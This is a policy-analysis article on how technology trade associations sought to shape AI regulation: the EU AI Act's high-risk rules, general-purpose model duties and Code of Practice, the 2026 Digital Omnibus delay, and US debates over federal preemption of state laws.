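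The US Chamber of Commerce followed on 23 September 2019 with ten principles, which it said more than 50 member companies had helped to write (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2019). Digital Watch's *US Chamber of Commerce releases AI principles* summarised them as calling on governments to be mindful of existing rules and take a risk-based approach. The Chamber also warned against a patchwork of state and local AI policies. None of the three industry bodies described above had mentioned state laws in 2016, when there were few on AI. By 2019 states had begun to pass them. Illinois, for example, had passed a law that August on employers' use of AI to assess video interviews.

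Associations then repeated these ideas in a series of official consultations. ITI (2018) commented on the federal AI research plan. In its *RFI* (2019), Business Roundtable, the chief executives' association, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, about technical standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) was still repeating its ten principles three years later, in comments to the Commerce Department on AI exports. Repetition takes little effort, and it probably matters most with officials who are new to a subject and need a starting list of options.

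### Associations that asked for laws

BSA (2021) broke with this caution on 8 June 2021, when it called on governments to make companies carry out impact assessments, which are documented reviews of possible harms, for high-risk uses of AI. The same day, it published *Confronting Bias*, a framework for finding and reducing bias at each stage of a system's life. The framework divides responsibility between the developers who build a system and the deployers who use it. BSA's members sell software to other businesses, so a law that divided responsibility this way would give them a limited and predictable duty and leave much of the rest to their customers. This may help explain why BSA was willing to ask for one.

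Impact assessments already had political backers when BSA supported them. In 2019, Canada had adopted them for automated decisions by its own federal departments. That April, Democrats in Congress had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required large companies to conduct them. BSA offered a version its members could accept.

BSA also took the idea directly to officials. Aaron Cooper, its vice president for global policy, testified before a House task force on AI that October (*Testimony of Aaron Cooper*, 2021). BSA also filed *Confronting Bias* with NIST, which had begun work on a general framework for managing AI risks. By then NIST (2021) had issued its own draft on AI bias. Comments on that draft opened on 21 June, less than two weeks after BSA launched its framework, which was too soon for NIST to have built the draft on BSA's work.

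The US Chamber moved more slowly, setting up a commission on AI in 2022 under two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson. Its *AI Commission Report* (2023) came out in March, a little over three months after the launch of ChatGPT. MediaPost's *Chamber Of Commerce Urges AI Regulation* quoted the report's warning that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy". The headline is accurate but could mislead, because the commission wanted laws to fill gaps in existing ones, focus on uses and outcomes, and be proportionate to risk. The Chamber had accepted the word "regulation" but kept most of the limits that associations had proposed since 2016.

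### DigitalEurope's seat in Brussels

European associations got closer to drafting policy. On 9 March 2018 the European Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which first met on 27 June, according to the European Commission (2018). The Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director-general of DigitalEurope, among the attendees. BusinessEurope, the main EU employers' body, also had a representative, according to the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *Swedish expert represents European industry in expert group on AI* (2018). The group had 52 members, including companies, academics and consumer and digital rights organisations.

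The group presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, such as human oversight and transparency, and a list of questions companies could use to check their own systems. DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) names Bonefeld-Dahl as co-rapporteur for this assessment list, so the head of a trade association helped lead work on the part of the document that companies would fill in. She praised the plan to pilot the list and called for "policy sandboxing", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator had already opened a sandbox in 2016.

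Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, was much less pleased. He wrote in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that he had worked on a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase. This is only one member's account, but it is specific, and the final guidelines do use the phrase "critical concerns" instead. Industry did not control the group, however, and in June 2019 the same experts recommended a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals and binding rules in proportion to risk.

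Within days, Bonefeld-Dahl (2019) argued in *AI* for a more "pragmatic approach to AI policy". Bonefeld-Dahl (2020) later described DigitalEurope's response to the Commission's AI consultation as building on its work in the expert group. The seat had given the association early knowledge of the Commission's thinking and given officials a reason to treat it as a partner, advantages that the Transparency Register's budget figures don't show.

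### How much credit do associations deserve?

Three later official texts can be compared with the associations' early positions. In February 2020 the European Commission published its White Paper on AI, which set out options for a law. That November the White House budget office issued guidance to federal agencies on regulating AI applications. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after two years of work.

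| Argument | Early association version | Later official version |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses, not the technology | CCIA, 2016 | NSTC, 2016; US guidance and White Paper, 2020 |
| Rely on existing law | CCIA and Application Developers Alliance, 2016 | NSTC, 2016; US guidance, 2020; White Paper only in part |
| Scale duties to risk | US Chamber, 2019 | White Paper and US guidance, 2020; NIST framework, 2023 |
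| Prefer voluntary standards | CCIA and Global Information Infrastructure Commission, 2016 | US guidance, 2020; NIST framework, 2023 |
| Avoid national or state differences | US Chamber, 2019 | White Paper and US guidance, 2020 |

Industry argued early on for regulating particular uses of AI, but academics reached the same position independently. A Stanford University panel of AI researchers concluded in September 2016 that regulating AI in general would be misguided, because the risks differ so much between fields. Governments also had a practical reason to agree, since most regulators already work by sector.

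The associations' argument that existing law could cover AI worked in the United States, where the government already leaned towards it, and largely failed in the EU, where the Commission did not. The US guidance told agencies to consider whether they needed new rules at all and to avoid needlessly hampering innovation. But President Trump had ordered agencies in January 2017 to remove two regulations for every new one, so his administration would probably have been reluctant to regulate AI even without the associations' prompting. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before she became Commission president in 2019, so the White Paper listed the many EU laws that already applied to AI and then raised the prospect of a new one.

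Scaling duties to risk is the idea least likely to have come from the associations. The Commission's expert group recommended it three months before the Chamber did, and a German government commission on data ethics proposed five levels of risk in October 2019, a proposal the White Paper cited. EU data protection law had used a similar approach since 2016. Although both used the phrase "risk-based approach", the Chamber saw it mainly as a reason to leave most AI alone, while the Commission saw it as a way to decide which systems needed binding rules.

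Voluntary standards were well established in American policy long before AI. A 1995 law told federal agencies to use standards developed by private bodies where practical, and NIST had published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. The Chamber praised NIST's work in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021), and BSA contributed its own framework. But a law enacted at the start of 2021 already required NIST's framework to be voluntary, so neither can have persuaded NIST to make it so. If associations influenced that decision, they did so while Congress was writing the law, and their comments to NIST could only affect the framework's contents.

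Associations have a stronger claim to have shaped the agenda on differing rules in the United States than in the European Union. Preventing national laws from dividing the single market is one of the Commission's main jobs, so it had reason to oppose differing rules without any lobbying. In the United States, complaints about a patchwork of state laws came mostly from business. The 2020 US guidance had limited reach, however. It allowed agencies to use their authority against inconsistent or burdensome state laws, but agencies can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given them, and Congress had passed no general AI law for them to enforce.

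## What did associations want from the EU AI Act, and what did they get?

The EU AI Act is a single law covering AI in every member state and nearly every sector. As the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain, it sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems face the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, its "provider", must manage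 its risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes carry only a duty of disclosure, and most other software carries no new duty. A separate chapter covers developers of general-purpose AI models, which other companies can build into many different products.

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. National governments, acting through the Council of the EU, agreed on their version in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then reached a deal in December 2023, after closed meetings known as trilogues. Associations thus had three official texts to choose from, and in their papers they often stated which institution's wording they preferred on a given article.

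### What the consultations showed

For *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), Batzdorfer and Santagiustina collected 857 submissions to the Commission from three consultation rounds between 20 February 2020 and 27 April 2021. The largest round, on the White Paper, drew 1,216 responses on its own, according to *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023). Batzdorfer and Santagiustina may have fewer because they gathered theirs by crawling the Commission's website.

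Tallberg and colleagues analysed 505 responses to the Commission's questionnaire, excluding anonymous responses, private citizens and organisations outside the EU. Companies and business associations submitted 201 of them. The researchers averaged ratings from 1 to 5 on six questions about possible harms, such as discrimination, and six about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. Business scored 3.92 on concern about AI, academic institutions 4.39 and non-governmental organisations 4.60. Their scores for the importance of mandatory requirements were 4.18, 4.54 and 4.72 respectively. Technology businesses scored about the same as other businesses on requirements. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

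So business wanted looser rules than other groups but still rated binding ones as important. But the questions were general, and a respondent could call human oversight very important while wanting its own product exempt from the law. The written comments already leaned that way. CCIA Europe warned that strict liability for AI (liability without proof of fault) would have "a chilling effect on innovation", and DigitalEurope wanted to avoid "burdensome requirements" for companies with customers around the world.

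Batzdorfer and Santagiustina compared 348 respondents' questionnaire ratings with their written comments, which a language model scored for concern. Relative to other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their comments than in their ratings, by about one standard deviation, the largest gap of any group. Public authorities showed the opposite pattern. But the sample included only 38 business associations, and the model's scores barely matched the ratings across all respondents (the correlation on safety was 0.03). The model judged whether a text discussed safety risks, so an association that argued at length that few systems are dangerous could still score as highly concerned. The ratings were also published on the same website as the comments, so the gap doesn't show a difference between public and private views. The two researchers don't interpret the gap as strategy,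 and the evidence doesn't support that interpretation.

### Which systems count as high-risk?

Associations accepted the idea of a law from the start but disputed its scope. DigitalEurope (2021) welcomed the proposal and mentioned its role in the Commission's expert group. DOT Europe (2021) wanted to limit the high-risk category to "dangerous and harmful applications", and BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* called the definition of AI too broad.

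Under the Commission's draft, every system used for a purpose listed in Annex III was high-risk, however small its role. A tool that only put CVs into a common format could have been classed as high-risk along with one that rejected applicants. The Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament proposed to count only systems that posed a "significant risk" of harm. A provider that claimed its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which could object within three months.

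Associations liked both exemptions and disliked the notification. In *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), CCIA Europe asked negotiators to keep both the Council's test and Parliament's, and to make notification "purely voluntary". In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), DigitalEurope proposed that a system should be high-risk only if it both posed a significant risk and materially influenced decisions. It feared that authorities would face hundreds of notifications a month and would object to gain time. It wanted providers instead to "document their assessment" and show it to an authority on request. BSA, the carmakers' association ACEA and others had urged Parliament not to deviate "significantly" from the Commission's proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*. On this point, however, the Commission's proposal was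 the strictest of the three texts, and associations were glad to see it changed.

Civil society groups wanted the opposite. PICUM, a Brussels group that defends undocumented migrants, told the Commission in 2020 that "a trusted external actor" must evaluate compliance. In September 2023 more than 100 civil society organisations asked the negotiators to drop the exemption because it let companies assess themselves.

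Under the final rule, published on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies only if the system meets at least one of four conditions, such as performing "a narrow procedural task" or merely improving work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and hand it over on request, almost exactly as DigitalEurope had proposed. It must also register, which DigitalEurope had not proposed.

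The striking overlap in wording is weak evidence of influence, even though DigitalEurope's paper came out less than eight weeks before the deal. The Council and Parliament texts both already contained an exemption, so by October 2023 one was almost certain and only its form was undecided. National governments also had their own reason to dislike the notification scheme, because their authorities would have had to staff it. Earlier lobbying may have helped put the exemptions into the two texts, but the papers are not enough to establish this, and the Council negotiates largely in private.

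CCIA Europe had also insisted that the exemption would be useful only with clear guidelines. Article 6 required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but in May 2026 it still had only a draft.

### Smaller requests, won and lost

The two 2023 papers contained many other requests. The table compares some of them with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| Request | Association | Final Act |
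|---|---|---|
| Allow emotion recognition at work for safety purposes | CCIA Europe | Ban, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Keep very large platforms' recommender systems off the high-risk list | CCIA Europe | Not on the list |
| No ban on exporting prohibited systems | CCIA Europe | No export ban |
| Keep systems meant to influence elections off the high-risk list | CCIA Europe | On the list |
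| No fundamental rights impact assessment by organisations that use high-risk systems | DigitalEurope | Compulsory for public bodies and some private users, such as lenders |
| A supervised testing scheme, or sandbox, in every member state | DigitalEurope | At least one per member state |
| At least 48 months before the rules apply | DigitalEurope | 24 months for most high-risk systems, 36 for those in regulated products |

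The first five requests were objections to Parliament's additions. The associations won three of them outright. They failed to remove the rights assessment, but it does not apply to most private companies. They also lost on the timetable at first, but a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties.

DigitalEurope also failed to get what its manufacturing members probably wanted most. It had asked for the bodies that already inspect medical devices or machinery to take on the AI checks without a new approval. The Act uses those bodies but requires an assessment of whether they are fit for the new work. DigitalEurope's *Digital simplification package* (2025) went further, making the integration of AI requirements into sectoral laws its first recommendation.

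### Who answers for a general-purpose model?

The Commission's 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission's reasoning was that "only high-risk use is regulated". A small firm that built a recruitment tool on a large developer's model would therefore be the provider and carry the legal duties. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed placing some of these duties on the model's developer.

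BSA led ten associations in a letter urging the EU to "reject the recent proposals on General Purpose AI", which they said would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" (BSA, 2022). The head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, said that large companies had asked some firms in its network to sign the letter, and that the alliance had advised them against it. Allied for Startups did sign. Its sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, although it said they had no vote on its positions. The US government sent the Council similar objections. In December 2022 the Council left the Commission to decide later how far the high-risk rules should apply to general purpose AI.

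Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) concluded that the "lobby blitz" had worked, because both the Council and Parliament had put off the question. Camille Schyns (2023), who wrote the full report, drew on documents from freedom of information requests, about a dozen interviews and a count of meetings declared by members of the European Parliament. By mid-January 2023 members had declared 1,012 meetings on AI, of which 391 were with companies and 174 with trade associations, together 56%. Google had the most, with 28, but the consumer federation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft, and the rights group EDRi had 11. DOT Europe, the only technology association in the top ten, had nine.

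The figures have large gaps, since most members and all assistants had no obligation to declare their meetings, and Council diplomats do not appear in the data. The figures also don't show what either side got from a meeting. The documents are better evidence. They show that Google and Microsoft argued to officials that duties should fall on whoever gives a model a high-risk use, as BSA argued in public.

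The verdict that industry had won did not last. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before the Council settled its position, and hundreds of millions of people soon heard about or used a product that fitted no category in the draft. Parliament responded with a new article on foundation models, the large models on which developers build other systems. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, a law firm's analysis, linked the amendments to the rapid growth of such models. Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament Adopts Its Version of AI Act* (2023) predicted that they would become the basis for negotiation because the other two texts were less developed. Parliament's version would have required developers of all foundation models to reduce risks to health, rights, democracy and the environment, and to involve independent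 experts. Developers of models meant for generative AI, such as chatbots, would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Associations were now opposing a text that was already advancing. CCIA Europe (2023) called the text "a clear departure" from the original approach, and in a July paper it called the copyright summary "simply unworkable in practice" because it would amount to listing the open web. That September, CCIA Europe and 14 other associations asked for rules on high-risk applications of the models rather than on the models themselves. In November, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), which CCIA, DOT Europe and ITI also signed, objected to a separate class of "high impact" models. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023) argued that such a class "cannot be measured and is not future proof".

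On 20 November, as Kelly reported in *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position to the associations, calling for "mandatory self regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. DigitalEurope backed the governments three days later. France and Germany had industrial reasons of their own. Germany had Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring with a former French digital minister among its advisers. Both governments hoped that these companies could compete with American labs. In 2022, before Mistral existed, France had proposed the same duties it now resisted.

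Lobbying intensified during the final talks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that 66% of Parliament's declared AI meetings in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–22. The share for senior Commission officials was 86%. A Council of the EU (2023) paper for the fifth trilogue still listed foundation models as unresolved.

The Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer of any such model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties, including model evaluation. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu,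 which reproduces the Act's text, defines that risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Whether the associations won depends on whether the law is compared with the Commission's draft or Parliament's text. They lost relative to the Commission's draft, which had no such chapter. They also lost on copyright, and the term "high impact" entered the law less than two weeks after six associations had objected to it. But they gained a good deal relative to Parliament's text. The duty to share information with companies further down the chain is close to what CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope had both said they could accept, most developers avoided the duty to reduce risks, and open-source models without systemic risk avoided most of the paperwork.

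The disputed summary later proved workable. The Commission drew up a mandatory template for the summary after receiving comments from 111 organisations and individuals, according to its *General FAQ*. The template asks for an overview of sources rather than a full list.

### The Code of Practice

Article 53 does not specify many details, including what counts as an adequate copyright policy. A Code of Practice provides them. Until a European technical standard exists, developers may rely on the code to show that they comply. Those that do not follow it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

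The arrangement resembles one that associations had asked for. The BSA-led statement of November 2023 called for a "co-regulatory process" in which companies and experts would help to shape the rules for foundation models, and DigitalEurope had wanted officials to write any guidelines on the Act together with industry. CCIA Europe had suggested that industry develop technical standards for managing copyright instead of the Act covering it. The code's copyright chapter commits signatories to technical measures, such as obeying the files that list pages web crawlers should not visit, but it supplements the legal duty rather than replacing it. France, Germany and Italy had also wanted codes, so the idea did not come only from associations.

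Independent experts chaired the drafting, which began in autumn 2024 with about a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and rights holders' groups. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl charged that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

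The charge about access is well founded, though there was an ordinary reason to hold the workshops, as the developers would have to carry out the measures. It is harder to show that access changed the text. The best evidence is that the third draft moved large-scale discrimination to a list of optional risks, when the first two had included it among those that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The final code requires them to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Developers had good reason to welcome a shorter list, but the drafters could have reached it without hearing from Meta. The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and simple software can discriminate too. One of the chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had also long been concerned with catastrophic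 risks.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. CCIA Europe complained that it still burdened developers disproportionately. Meta refused to sign, while Google and Microsoft signed. All three companies were on DigitalEurope's membership list in October 2023. An association whose members are split in this way can ask for a lighter code on behalf of all of them, but it can hardly advise them on whether to sign.

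## Did associations win the 2026 delay of the AI Act?

Under the AI Act as first adopted, the duties for most high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them (an omnibus is an EU law that amends several others). According to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". Technology associations had asked for a delay early and repeatedly, but so had several governments and many large European manufacturers, and the technical standards that companies needed were late.

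### Thirteen months from refusal to law

CCIA Europe called on EU leaders to pause the Act in June 2025. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year halt. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day. In September the Commission invited comments on simplifying its digital laws, and associations repeated the request in some of the 513 responses. On 19 November the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which included a delay.

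The Commission tied the delay to technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, the company must work out what counts as adequate human oversight or data quality. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. They would apply six months after that confirmation for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. Even without that confirmation, they would apply by 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

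The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March. Both dropped the link to standards and adopted the two latest possible dates as fixed dates. On 10 April, 15 associations, including BSA, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and ITI, welcomed the fixed dates in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and asked for further changes. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over regulated products. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and it became law on 27 July.

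### What the omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the AI Act's rules for Annex III uses by 16 months and for AI in regulated products by 12. The rules for products now apply 48 months after the Act came into force in August 2024, the minimum that DigitalEurope requested in 2023.

The delay benefits companies beyond the extra months because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Lawmakers also confirmed that if a company sells one unit of a system before then, later units of the same design are exempt too. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly may therefore never have to comply. Of the exempt systems, only those meant for public authorities have a deadline to comply, in August 2030.

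The omnibus also extends simplified paperwork and lower maximum fines from small firms to companies with up to 750 employees, and softens the duty to make staff competent in AI. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which applied from 2 December 2026, also covers general image tools if such output is foreseeable and the maker has no reasonable safeguards. The Commission had not proposed this "nudification" ban, which Agence Europe linked to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. ACT, an app developers' association that had signed the April statement, pointed out that the rules for general-purpose models did not change.

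### The article-by-article analysis

The most detailed argument that industry shaped these changes is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). It came out in January, so it covers the Commission's proposal and not the final law. For each change, the campaigners described the likely effect and set the Commission's new wording beside quotations from lobbying papers. Most of the quotations on AI come from responses to the Commission's autumn consultation.

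The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) covers eight changes, seven of them close to the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby thought insurers' lobbying had been decisive for the eighth, which concerns automated decisions about individuals. Only three of the eight changes are to the AI Act. The other five concern privacy law and belong to a separate proposal, which was still under negotiation in May 2026. That month, BSA criticized the direction of the talks among governments in *EU Member States and Policymakers Must Not Undermine the Ambition*.

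This method starts from what the Commission proposed and looks for someone in industry who had asked for it, so it misses requests that the Commission turned down. With 513 responses to search, most proposals would resemble something that somebody had wanted. On the AI Act, the analysis also quotes only industry, so it cannot show whether governments or public bodies had asked for the same thing.

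CCIA wanted the Act to start at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or standards became available. DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after standards were published. The Commission's proposal also tied the start date to when standards were ready, so it shared more with these requests than a wish for more time. But the Commission offered 12 months only for products, and it added final dates that neither association had asked for in the quoted passages. Parliament and the Council then removed the link to standards, and by April CCIA was among the associations welcoming the fixed dates. An association that changes its request to match what lawmakers have already agreed will look more successful than it was.

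DOT Europe asked the Commission to stop making providers list exempt Annex III systems in a public EU database, and the Commission proposed this. The campaigners count DigitalEurope as a match too, but DigitalEurope wanted to abolish all registration along with the databases, and the Commission kept both for high-risk systems. The campaigners also exaggerated when they wrote that the change would remove "any possibility of public oversight". It would have been a serious loss for journalists and rights groups, who could no longer have seen who claimed the exemption, but authorities could still have asked for a provider's documented assessment. The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change in January. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry, which no longer has to summarise why the provider thinks its system is exempt.

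**Data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive matters.** The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. ITI and Google asked for the same permission for all AI systems and general-purpose models. The Commission proposed this extension, and it is now law. This is the closest of the three matches, though the passage that campaigners quote as evidence mostly restates the old rule for high-risk systems, and the extension comes in the next paragraph. The campaigners warned that companies would gather sensitive data to train AI. The final text allows its use only where "strictly necessary" to deal with bias, and companies must delete the data afterwards. The Commission had loosened the "strictly necessary" test, but lawmakers restored it. The change also had a reason unrelated to industry, since an agency can hardly check whether its software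 treats ethnic groups differently without using data on ethnicity.

The associations' later papers confirm that the quotations are a fair account of what the associations wanted, whether or not the quotations explain the Commission's reasons. DigitalEurope was still asking for a delay in March, and the April statement repeats the request on registration.

### How the associations replied

The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that invites companies to answer allegations against them, approached eight of the companies and associations named in the analysis. CCIA declined to comment, according to the centre's *CCIA did not respond*. The centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. The lack of comment from these four organisations isn't evidence for either side.

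DigitalEurope answered in writing on 23 February. It rejected the Big Tech label and argued that the campaigners had attributed positions to it selectively. It said its work on the omnibus centred on "structural simplification" for machinery makers, health technology companies and other industries. It did not dispute any of the quotations.

The reply is persuasive about DigitalEurope's priorities. On 12 March, DigitalEurope published the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) with 47 other associations, including those of Europe's carmakers and medical technology companies. They wanted AI in all regulated products to come under existing product law instead of the AI Act's own requirements. The Commission had not proposed this, so an analysis that started from the proposal could not detect what DigitalEurope probably wanted most. The 48 associations also asked for a separate,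 faster law containing only the delay, as the EU had passed for sustainability reporting in 2025, but the EU granted neither request.

### Who else wanted a delay?

Lawmakers explained in the preamble to the omnibus that the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late, which was true. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Late standards explain why some delay was likely, but not why it had to last 16 months. The Act already allowed the Commission to write substitute specifications if the standards bodies failed to deliver.

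Governments were also asking for more time. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and on 18 November, the day before the Commission's proposal, Germany and France jointly called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. EU leaders had also asked the Commission to simplify legislation in general. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts ten omnibus packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. Technology associations can hardly have caused most of those. The United States was also putting pressure on the EU. In April 2026, EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* urged the EU to resist the Trump administration's attempts to weaken EU digital laws.

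Some companies lobbied the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, without going through an association. The heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed a group called the European Tech Creators, with regular access to her. According to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*, the group met her in late April 2026, and within a week the EU institutions were moving towards a deal. According to the same article, Germany had been pressing for lighter rules independently. Airbus's chief executive described the group's work as "a lobbying exercise for successful Europe".

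Parliament and the Council had both accepted the new dates a month before the meeting, so its suspicious-looking timing is weak evidence that it affected the delay. Von der Leyen also does not vote on legislation, although the Commission takes part in the final talks. If the executives changed anything, it was probably the treatment of regulated products, which was still in dispute. Even there, manufacturers got much less than they had asked for.

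### What the associations did not get

The April statement supported the new dates and, in principle, the nudification ban. The table shows its other main requests. The requests on grace periods concern two transparency duties. Companies whose tools generate content must mark it in a machine-readable way, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them.

| Request by the 15 associations | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law |
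|---|---|---|
| Put AI in all regulated products under product law | No sector moved | Only machinery moved |
| 12 months' grace for marking AI-generated content | Six months | Four months, to 2 December 2026 |
| The same grace for disclosing deepfakes | None | None |
| Grace for systems launched after 2 August 2026 as well | None | None |
| No registration of systems exempt from the high-risk duties | Registration abolished | Registration kept, with a shorter entry |

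The associations did not fully achieve any of their five goals. The law gave them less on marking and registration than the Commission had offered. Parliament supported them on regulated products, but they got what they wanted for only one sector. However, the Commission must decide by August 2027 which other sectors have product laws that already give equal protection, so that the AI Act's duties can be reduced there.

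### How much does a match prove?

The delay is the associations' biggest gain, but their influence on it is the hardest to establish, because many others also wanted it and the reason lawmakers gave was real. Some postponement would probably have happened without the associations. Their most likely contribution came in the summer of 2025, when they and the chief executives kept the idea of a pause under discussion while the Commission was still rejecting it. They may also have influenced the way the Commission linked the deadline to the standards that companies are waiting for, but that is an obvious solution, and officials could have reached it alone.

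The Commission's proposal to drop the registration requirement is better evidence of influence, because DOT Europe had asked for exactly that change and late standards did not explain it. The Commission argued, as DOT Europe had, that registration was a disproportionate burden on systems that were not high-risk. It published no impact assessment, where it would normally compare options, saying the amendments were technical. The match in wording does not settle whether DOT Europe influenced the proposal, because officials may already have had the idea. Internal drafts from before the consultation could show whether they did. Even if the associations persuaded the Commission, they did not persuade Parliament and the Council, which restored the requirement.

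## Why have associations not won a single US federal rulebook for AI?

Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI laws, although technology associations have asked for one for years. They have had to persuade Congress to pass a law at all, whereas in Brussels they argued over the contents of one that was almost certain to pass. For many of them, the main attraction of a federal law is that it would stop states from passing their own.

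Preemption normally takes an act of Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither party has had that many seats since the campaign began. So preemption needs votes from both parties, and the Democrats who might support it want federal duties on AI developers in return. Some associations object to those duties, and many state officials of both parties object to preemption on any terms.

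The associations' complaint about a patchwork of state rules has grown stronger since the US Chamber of Commerce warned of one in 2019. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and in the same analysis estimated the federal savings from preemption at about $600 billion. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Such conflicts cost money, and small firms are hurt most. But a state law can also be the only law on its subject, and removing it then leaves companies with no rule to follow on that subject.

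### A moratorium with nothing in its place

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the reconciliation bill, a large package of taxes and spending. They chose that bill because the Senate can pass it with a simple majority. Everything in a reconciliation bill must concern the budget, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the moratorium would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. Congress would have put no federal standard in their place.

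Writing for the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a small trade body, Wright and Britt hoped Congress would pass the moratorium and extend it to at least the state data privacy laws that had no regulations yet.

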